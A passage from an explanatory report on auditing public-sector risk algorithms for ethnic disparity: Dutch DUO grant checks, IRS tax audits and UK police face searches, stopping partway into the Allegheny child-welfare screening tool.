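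DWP is testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. As with advances, staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP's current review programme selects some claims at random and others by risk. If DWP keeps doing this and takes enough claims from each group, it could measure what the new model misses and whom it wrongly flags before using the model on a large scale.

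## Measuring ethnic disparity without ethnic records in Dutch student grant checks and US tax audits

DWP could not compare ethnic groups because too few of the claimants it flagged had answered an optional question about their ethnicity, and many agencies never ask. In the Netherlands, an outside team had the national statistics office link a grant agency's files to population records. In the United States, researchers used names and addresses to estimate how much more often the tax authority audits Black taxpayers than others.

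### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to look for students who claimed it while still living at home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out the full calculation:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

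The education factor ran from 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2) to 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were younger and lived closer to their parents. The adjustment of up to 30 points depended on discrepancies in the registered ages and on how long the student had lived away.

A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For example, a student aged 23 or 24 who lived 2 to 5 km from home got 55 points for age and distance. With no other adjustment, education level changed the score to 66 (high risk) at the lowest vocational levels and 44 (medium risk) at university. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), DUO gave some students higher scores without proper justification and never evaluated how well the algorithm worked.

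The profile did not include ethnicity, but two of its criteria, education level and distance from parents, were proxies for it, as neighbourhood may be in OXREC. In 2014, 63% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European migration background, compared with 13% at university. The share was also much higher among students who lived near their parents. The age criterion partly offset the effect of the other two, because students with a non-European migration background were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points.

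### Group statistics from linked records

Journalists reported in June 2023 that DUO's checks mostly affected students with a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that these early findings relied on surnames and estimates. The consultancy PwC then used migration statistics for postcode areas, but could not say for certain whether DUO had treated similar students equally.

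DUO had also hired the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, which published its results in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The measurement took three steps:

1. DUO sent Statistics Netherlands its data on grant recipients, including each student's risk category, whether staff had selected the student for a check, and the outcome.
2. Statistics Netherlands linked these data to its own records of where the students and their parents were born.
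3. It counted the students of each origin in 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20, and returned only the counts. It rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

DUO and Algorithm Audit therefore never received any individual student's origin. Statistics Netherlands published the tables and Algorithm Audit published its code, so outsiders can check the calculations even though DUO commissioned the work.

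The data record country of birth, which only roughly indicates ethnicity. A student has a migration background if the student or at least one parent was born abroad. Migrants' grandchildren count as Dutch if they and their parents were born in the Netherlands, so the audit could not show whether DUO treated them differently.

### The disparity at each step

The figures below are for 2014, the last year when all types of student could apply for the grant. The last column compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin.

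| Step | Students | Share with a non-European background | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | At least 20 |

Algorithm Audit reported all these ratios except the last, which can be calculated from the shares. Even if everyone else with a finding of misuse was of Dutch origin, people of Dutch origin accounted for only 13.7% of the findings but 71.7% of recipients.

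Staff added to the disparity when they worked through regional lists in order of risk score and decided whom to check. If they had picked high-risk students at random, about 36% of those selected would have had a non-European background. The actual share was 74%. A high-risk student with a non-European background was 5.5 times as likely to be selected as a high-risk student of Dutch origin. Among low-risk students, the ratio was 1.8.

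The order of the list could explain part of the 5.5, since "high risk" covers every score from 60 to 180 and staff started at the top. It cannot explain most of it, because only 43.5% of students in the highest category, for scores of 80 and above, had a non-European background.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate what caused the disparity in staff selection. Staff had instructions to exclude student houses from home visits, and to consider whether a student was registered with relatives and how far away the parents lived. These instructions may have contributed to the disparity. Distance therefore counted twice, first in the score and then in the manual selection. An auditor could test for prejudice separately from the effect of the instructions by giving staff files that differ only in the student's name.

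The findings of misuse are harder to interpret. About 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. Algorithm Audit attributed the high number of findings in the first group largely to excessive checks. More checks can explain a higher number of findings, but not why a larger share of visits led to one. Staff may have had stronger evidence in these cases, misuse may have been more common in this group, or inspectors may have judged similar homes differently.

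The available data cannot distinguish between these explanations. DUO had also checked some students at random, but too few to compare misuse between groups. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits. DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups, but this is only weak evidence that its findings were equally reliable across groups, because DUO decided the objections itself and not everyone objected.

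A single average can hide a disparity, as it did in 2019. That year, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk. But many students with a non-European background had no score, because DUO did not know where their parents lived. Among students with a score, the group counts imply that 48% of those with a non-European background were rated high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

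### Apology and compensation

In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. In November it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks. It had little choice, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, because a court had ruled that DUO obtained its evidence against one student illegally.

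The education ministry accepted liability for further damage in April 2026. It plans to offer €500 to about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who had to repay money or pay a fine (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). People in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who actually lived at home, because DUO's evidence against them was also unlawful.

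### Clustering students without data on origin

Holstege and colleagues, some of whom worked for Algorithm Audit, also tested a method that needs no data on origin. Their software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits it into smaller clusters of students with similar characteristics. At each step it tries to split the cluster in which the high-risk rating varies most. It keeps a split only if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than before. The researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20% to avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias.

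The software found three clusters in the 2014 data, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students were high risk. To check the result, the researchers used the statistics on origin to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of students in these clusters had a non-European background.

This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the software received the same three characteristics that the profile used. It was bound to find that students with high-scoring characteristics had high scores, which an auditor could have seen in the table of points. Only the data from Statistics Netherlands showed that the third cluster contained many students with a migration background.

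The clusters also depend on the settings. In the version Algorithm Audit published in 2024, the cluster with the highest share of high-risk students contained only students at the higher vocational levels (MBO 3-4), not those at the lowest levels, where the share with a non-European background was highest.

The method would also struggle to find the disparity that staff added. If staff choose between two students with the same education, age and distance based on their names, the method will still put them in the same cluster. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, who must decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination. The tool is more useful for complex models, where an auditor cannot read the rules from a table.

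### From a name and address to a probability of race

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not record taxpayers' race either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 tax audits, in which the IRS checks whether a return is correct. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 people.

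The calculation starts with the share of Black people in the population, about 12%, or odds of 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are five times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's block group. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 gives 360 to 88, or a probability of about 80% that the taxpayer is Black.

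The researchers took the figures for first names from mortgage applications and the figures for surnames and areas from census data. Multiplying the three clues assumes that they are independent among people of the same race, but often they are not. If a surname is common mainly in certain neighbourhoods, the formula partly counts the same information twice.

The US Treasury itself uses similar methods. According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), its tax analysts have estimated how much people of different races benefit from the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

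### How the probabilities give upper and lower bounds

Even accurate probabilities do not reveal which of the audited taxpayers are Black. The researchers therefore made two estimates. In this invented example, the auditor knows only the probabilities and the overall audit rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability of being Black | 80% | 20% |
| Black taxpayers audited | 240 of 8,000 | 40 of 2,000 |
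| Other taxpayers audited | 40 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 |
| Overall audit rate | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The true audit rates are 2.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

The first method treats everyone in group 1 as 80% Black and 20% non-Black, and divides the audits accordingly. The estimated audit rates are 2.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.52% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.96 points. The gap is too small because the method assumes that everyone in a group has the same audit rate, while the IRS in the example audits Black taxpayers more often even within each group.

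The second method draws a straight line through the two groups' audit rates. The rate rises by 1.6 points as the probability rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by 2.67 points from 0% to 100%. This estimate is too high because the method attributes to race a difference that also exists among non-Black taxpayers. Those in group 1 are audited more often than those in group 2, perhaps because they have lower incomes.

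The true gap lies between the two estimates if both patterns point in the same direction. If they point in opposite directions, both estimates can be too low or both too high. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to voter registrations in North Carolina, where many voters state their race. Both patterns were present among taxpayers overall and among people who claimed the earned income tax credit. The second pattern was unclear among people who did not claim the credit, so the upper bound is less certain for them.

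Wrong probabilities also shift the estimates. If the method gave group 1 a probability of 70% instead of 80%, the lower estimate in the example would fall to about 0.8 points and the upper one would rise to 3.2. In the North Carolina data, the real method seemed to somewhat underestimate the probabilities for people who claimed the credit. Correcting for this, or basing the probabilities only on neighbourhood, left the main results largely unchanged.

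### Which taxpayers the IRS audited

The lower estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, and the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The researchers found similar results for other years from 2010 to 2018.

Much of the difference involved the earned income tax credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but even among claimants the IRS audited them 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. In the researchers' main calculation, this difference among claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap, but other ways of dividing the gap gave 32% to 83%.

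Software chose about three quarters of the audited claims without manual review, and race was not one of its inputs. Unlike at DUO, staff selection therefore could not have caused most of the disparity. The total amount of tax that people underreported did not explain it either. When the researchers used almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to compare people with similar amounts of underreporting, the audit rate was still higher for Black claimants.

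### How the prediction target changes the disparity

Taxpayers can underreport tax by claiming credits they are not entitled to or by hiding income. In its main program for auditing these claimants, the IRS looked for wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for all underreported tax instead but audited the same share of claimants.

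| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows based on actual amounts assume that the IRS could know the result of an audit before doing it. Even with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the IRS would still audit Black claimants more, so better prediction alone would not remove the disparity, whereas changing the target reverses it.

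The two targets lead auditors to different mistakes. Credit overclaims often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error more common among Black claimants. The rules are complicated, and an unmarried partner who helps support a child may be unable to claim that child. The largest amounts of underreported tax came mostly from business owners who hid so much income that they seemed to qualify for the credit, and these taxpayers were disproportionately non-Black.

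Cost is the best argument for continuing to target credit overclaims. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Audits aimed at total underreporting would find more tax on average, about $10,200 each instead of $6,000, but would cost roughly ten times as much. Audits aimed at credit overclaims would therefore find about six times as much per dollar spent. The IRS could defend its choice on a fixed budget, but this calculation leaves out the burden on taxpayers. The IRS usually withholds a low-income taxpayer's refund until the audit is over.

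In May 2023, after the researchers released their first results, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of audits by post focused on this credit and similar ones. Fewer audits would narrow the percentage-point gap between the audit rates of Black and other taxpayers, but the ratio between those rates could stay the same unless the IRS also changed how it selected people. An auditor could check both measures by repeating the estimate for later tax years.

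### Accuracy, privacy and access

| | Record linkage | Inferred race | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Counts for each group | A range for the disparity | Groups with unusual outcomes, origin unknown |
| Main weakness | Broad categories and rounding | Wrong probabilities or assumptions | Misses differences within clusters |
| Who handles sensitive data | The statistics office | Whoever calculates the probabilities | Nobody |
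| Access needed | Case data and a statistics office | Names, addresses, outcomes and a sample with known race | Case data without names |
| Legal basis in the EU | Statistics law | An exception for sensitive data | Ordinary data protection rules |

Record linkage is the most accurate of the three methods where a country has good population records, but it is less reliable for small groups. In 2019, for example, DUO's staff selected only about 60 low-risk students, so rounding counts to the nearest ten could noticeably change the result. Group statistics can also reveal personal information. If all 20 students in a published group had a non-European background, DUO would know each student's origin.

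Inferring race doesn't require population records on individuals, but it does require names that differ between groups and a sample in which race is known. It can also expose individuals if an agency keeps the probabilities and uses them in decisions. In the US study, Treasury economists did the work that required names and gave the other researchers anonymised results. This protected taxpayers but made outsiders depend on the Treasury for the most sensitive step.

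### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or health, with limited exceptions. National law can allow such use for statistical purposes with suitable safeguards, which makes record linkage by a statistics office possible. Calculating the probability of each person's ethnicity from their surname would likely need an exception too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly.

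The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. They had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to agencies that use AI and to systems that are not high-risk.

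This helps agencies test their own systems more than it helps independent auditors. The exception applies to those who supply or use AI, so an outside auditor would need another legal basis or would have to work on the agency's behalf. An agency may also find it hard to prove that it needs to hold ethnic data itself if a statistics office can provide group counts. The exception probably would not have covered DUO's profile, which may not count as AI because people wrote its table of points.

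DUO may face these questions again soon. It has selected students for checks at random since June 2023, but Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO is preparing a new risk model. In June 2026, a state commission against discrimination and racism advised the government to stop such profiling, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

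The ministry wants a model that is effective and does not discriminate, but it lacks enough reliable data to validate one. Unlike the old checks, the random checks do not have the selective labels problem. If DUO has done enough of them, Statistics Netherlands could link them to its records, and an auditor could compare the new model's errors between groups before DUO uses it to select anyone.

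## Face searches by UK police and the human check on each match

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that UK police use to search for faces. It used photographs of volunteers who had stated their ethnicity, and it knew who was in each picture, so it could calculate the software's error rates directly. The auditors of student grants and tax returns had to look up or estimate people's ethnicity, and could not always tell whether a suspicion had been right. But NPL did not test the police staff who check the software's results, and the government's main reply to the findings was that these checks protect the public.

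### From an image to a list of faces

Police use a retrospective search when they have a picture of someone they want to identify. They compare it with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, which are photographs that forces take of people they detain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make around 25,000 searches a month. A search has five steps:

1. An officer sends a picture, perhaps from a CCTV camera, a doorbell or social media, to a trained operator. This is the probe image.
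2. The software compares the face with those in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It returns a list of the most similar faces with scores above a threshold.
4. The operator decides whether any of them is the person in the probe image.
5. If the operator finds a match, an investigating officer reviews it and must look for other evidence before acting on it.

Innocent people can appear on these lists because forces have kept photographs of people they never charged. The High Court ruled against this in 2012, but in 2023 a former biometrics commissioner said the database probably still held several million unlawful images, according to Computer Weekly.

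The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return at least one face above the threshold. A search counts once, however many wrong faces it returns. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right face.

As with fraud flags, neither rate measures how often a result is correct, because that also depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database.

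### What the laboratory tested

The Home Office and the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser commissioned the test, and the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) on 4 December 2025. The software tested was version 5.5 of a Cognitec product that police use to search the national database.

The probe images showed 401 volunteers: actors, extras and police cadets. London's Metropolitan Police had collected the pictures, which included custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs and selfies, in 2022. NPL placed pictures of the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a picture in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not.

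With no threshold, the software put the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns a list of wrong faces for everyone who is not in the database. NPL therefore repeated the analysis at several thresholds:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
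| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Most of that difference came from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 also had higher rates than older people.

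The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, but the difference was only about 5 percentage points. At 0.70, the rate was 4.4 times as high and the difference was 39 points. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise. The standard error of the rate for white people was as large as the rate itself, as it would be if there had been only one false positive. Two more false positives among white people would then have cut the ratio by two thirds.

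Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. Missed matches do not harm the suspect, though they may leave a victim's case unsolved.

### Who appears on the lists

A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image and is usually, but not always, from the same group. How often a group appears on false lists therefore also depends on whom police search for. NPL estimated that if the probe images had the same mix of people as police arrests, Asian men would be about 7% of the people in those images but 27% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 69% of the people in the images and 29% of those matches. The shares of false matches would differ in the real database, which does not have equal numbers from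 each group.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison had the same small chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% among 180,000 images would become about 19% among 19 million. The test found no false positives at 0.90, but the true rate there could still be about 0.08%, which would become about 8%. These figures are rough because some faces have many more lookalikes than others, but they suggest that the laboratory's false positive rates should not be applied to the national database without another test.

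### Which threshold the police used

The Home Office did not publish the threshold police used, but said that at this setting the software found the true match in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, the software achieved this at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, but not at 0.85. Police therefore probably used a threshold at which false positive rates clearly differed between groups. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

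NPL gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the findings that September. Their coordinating body, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), ordered a higher, stricter threshold for matches but reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about getting fewer leads, according to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

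That fall looks like a heavy loss, but it does not show how many real suspects the police missed. In this invented example, two sets of 1,000 searches produce the same percentages:

| Searches that return | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| The right person, lower threshold | 150 | 500 |
| Only wrong people, lower threshold | 410 | 60 |
| The right person, higher threshold | 138 | 140 |
| Only wrong people, higher threshold | 2 | 0 |
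| True matches lost | 12 | 360 |

In set A, the higher threshold removes 12 true matches and 408 useless lists. In set B, it removes 360 true matches, which could happen if blurred CCTV pictures of the right person often get low scores. The NPCC could have found out which set was closer to the truth by taking identifications confirmed by other evidence and counting how many the higher threshold would have removed.

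The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads in Scottish records of 4,006 searches, or 2%. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and the rest from a separate database of child abuse images. This low success rate seems to fit set A better than set B, unless police failed to record many successes. The 2% is consistent with the laboratory's 99%, because many suspects are not in the database and many probe images are poor.

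In March 2026, Jones told parliament that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the police inspectorate, reports that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If that figure is the same measure as the earlier 56%, police were not using the strict setting.

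### How well people choose from a list

In response to the test, the Home Office said that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every potential match, and that police do not act on the software's result alone. NPL had excluded this human check from its test. Psychologists have studied such checks, but not with the operators who search the British database.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of people using a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photographs and listed the most similar faces. Participants decided whether any of them showed the applicant. Students made errors on more than half the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system daily at work did no better than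 students. Specialist facial examiners, who have long training in comparing faces, did about 20 percentage points better.

Most people can tell two random strangers apart, but the operator's task is harder because the software searches millions of photographs for the faces most like the one submitted. A larger database supplies closer lookalikes, so the task can get harder even if the software gets better.

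The 2015 result is early, and passport photographs differ from CCTV pictures. Later work confirms that specialists do better. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues asked people to judge whether 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The median AUC, the measure used to test OXREC, was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.87 for "facial reviewers" and 0.68 for students. Facial reviewers make quicker comparisons in their jobs than examiners do, and are probably closer to police operators. But participants had months to finish and saw one pair at a time, so police operators with a list of faces and other cases waiting may do worse.

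*Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested novices and specialist staff before and after professional courses. Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on some tests. An operator's training is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the force also tests its operators.

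The order of the list can influence reviewers as well. The best evidence comes from fingerprints, where software also ranks candidates for an expert. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) added 3,680 lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to pick a wrong print near the top of the list, even when the right one was further down. Automation bias affects face comparison too. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that prior "same person" labels influenced people's judgements.

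The investigating officer makes the second check, after the operator has declared a match. If each of them wrongly accepted one in five false matches and they judged independently, one in 25 false matches would pass both checks, compared with one in five if the officer simply followed the operator.

Human review can still add a great deal. Phillips and colleagues found that combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' judgements. But the examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces separately, whereas a police operator sees only the faces the software has chosen.

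### Whether the check removes the disparity

A human check can stop most false matches from reaching an investigator without changing the ratio between groups' error rates. At a threshold of 0.70, the software's false positive rates were 51.0% for Black people and 11.6% for white people. If operators wrongly accepted a face from one in ten lists of false matches, whatever the group, the rates after review would be 5.1% and 1.2%. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black people would still be 4.4 times the rate for white people. To remove the disparity, operators would have to wrongly accept false matches of Black people less than a quarter as often as those of white people.

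British police officers, most of whom are white, may be worse at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people. In *The Other-Race Effect Does Not Rely on Memory* (2011), Megreya, White and Burton asked British and Egyptian participants to find a face in a line-up of ten, and both groups did worse with faces from the other country. If officers accepted a face from 15% of false lists of Black people and 10% of false lists of white people, the ratio would rise to about 6.6.

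Long lists make mistakes more likely. If an operator has a 2% chance of mistaking any one lookalike for the suspect, the chance of at least one such mistake is 15% with eight faces and 48% with 32. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that in November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list.

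Wilding also describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026. The software had suggested him as a match for a burglar in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had been working at the time and had never been to the town, but police kept him in a cell for about ten hours before interviewing him. He said that when he asked officers whether the suspect in the picture looked like him, they laughed at how little the two looked alike. Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the software might have contributed to the arrest. They said it was not racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves, but that human check failed to catch the false match.

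Other evidence is especially important when police search for a suspect across the whole country. The closest lookalike among 19 million photographs could live anywhere, so an officer should first ask whether the person could have been at the scene. A witness picking the same face from a set of photographs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the offender.

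Two known cases do not give an error rate. According to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. This is weak reassurance because a force can report an error only if it recognises the error and records that a face search led to the arrest. The count also leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

### What police would have to record

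An auditor cannot calculate the error rate of software and staff together by multiplying NPL's figures by those from White and colleagues. The passport study used other software, other pictures and other people, and operators probably make more mistakes on the same blurred images that cause trouble for the software. The auditor would need a record of each police search that includes:

- the probe image, its source and the threshold
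- the full list of faces, with scores and order
- each reviewer's decision, and whether the second reviewer knew the first one's
- the other evidence that officers collected before they acted
- what happened to the person, including questioning, arrest and release
- the suspect's true identity, if police later established it, and how

The records must cover searches in which operators rejected every face. Otherwise the auditor can count some of the false matches that operators accepted but none of the correct matches they rejected. Police will also find out more often whether a match was correct when they pursue the person. DWP has the same selective labels problem with benefit claims it doesn't flag. As with DWP's referrals, a blind second review of a random sample would help. Specialist examiners could do this review, but they would make mistakes too, so the auditor should use cases with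 fingerprint or DNA evidence to measure how many. Another option is to insert searches with known answers into the operators' work, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

To compare groups, the auditor would need the ethnicity, sex and age of both the suspects and the people on the lists. The most useful result would be, for each group, the number of people per 100,000 in the database whom police wrongly question or arrest each year. This number includes the effects of the software, the staff and the choice of whom to search for.

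### Inspections and plans for a new law

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, learned of the bias only about a week before the Home Office published the test. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO then audited police forces, and the audits covered Leicestershire Police's retrospective searches. In August 2026 it reported that compliance was "inconsistent overall" and that forces needed clearer records, better training and proper sources for their images, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

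The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the manual safeguards worked and whether the bias had affected anyone. It reported in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some made too few other enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the software's results. Operators also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches.

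These findings contradict the claim that officers always seek other evidence. They do not show how often the check fails, which is hard to establish because the logs are patchy. Pete Fussey, a professor and former police adviser on face recognition, pointed out that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on the technology, said police remained committed to using it responsibly.

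The Home Office has bought replacement software from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that, in NPL's test, the software found every true match and produced no false positives for any group within a range of thresholds. If that result holds for poor images and the full database, the software could largely remove the trade-off that led police to keep the lower threshold. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* asked the Home Office whether police would have to stay within the range that NPL had found to be fair, how many mistaken arrests there have been, and how it tracks them.

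On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but, in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), asked for more detail on the body's audit powers, expertise and resources. To audit face searches, the body would need the power to test operators as well as software and to make every force record outcomes in the same way.

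## How child protection staff in Allegheny County responded to wrong scores

The child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept better records than the British police, who kept too few to show how often their staff catch a false match. Researchers could therefore find out how the agency's staff responded when a software fault showed them wrong risk scores for more than a year.

### From a phone call to a score

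Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges child abuse, such as bodily injury. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate other reports, most of which concern neglect, and a supervisor reviews their decisions. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may ask a court to remove the child. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, but a child may remain in danger if staff don't investigate when they should.

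Since August 2016, hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of facts from county records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version had two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

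A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which made investigation the default. Staff could close the report only with a supervisor's approval. They needed no special approval to investigate a family with a low score, so the rule made high scores harder to override than low ones.

### How researchers found the wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's inputs. Some returned zero instead of the real value, so a family with a long history of contact with the agency could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score staff saw with the score the same model later gave on the correct records. The recalculated score may not exactly match the one staff should have seen, because some facts, such as who the suspected perpetrator is, change as a case develops.

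The study covers decisions from January 2015, before the tool's launch, to December 2017. The researchers excluded reports without a displayed score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports with 27,575 records of individual children. Most displayed scores were equal to or close to the intended ones.

The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool at all, since people who ignore every score will also ignore the wrong ones. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but not the same kinds of reports. Where the intended score called for a mandatory flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers then looked at decisions made after the launch:

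| Displayed result | Intended result | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
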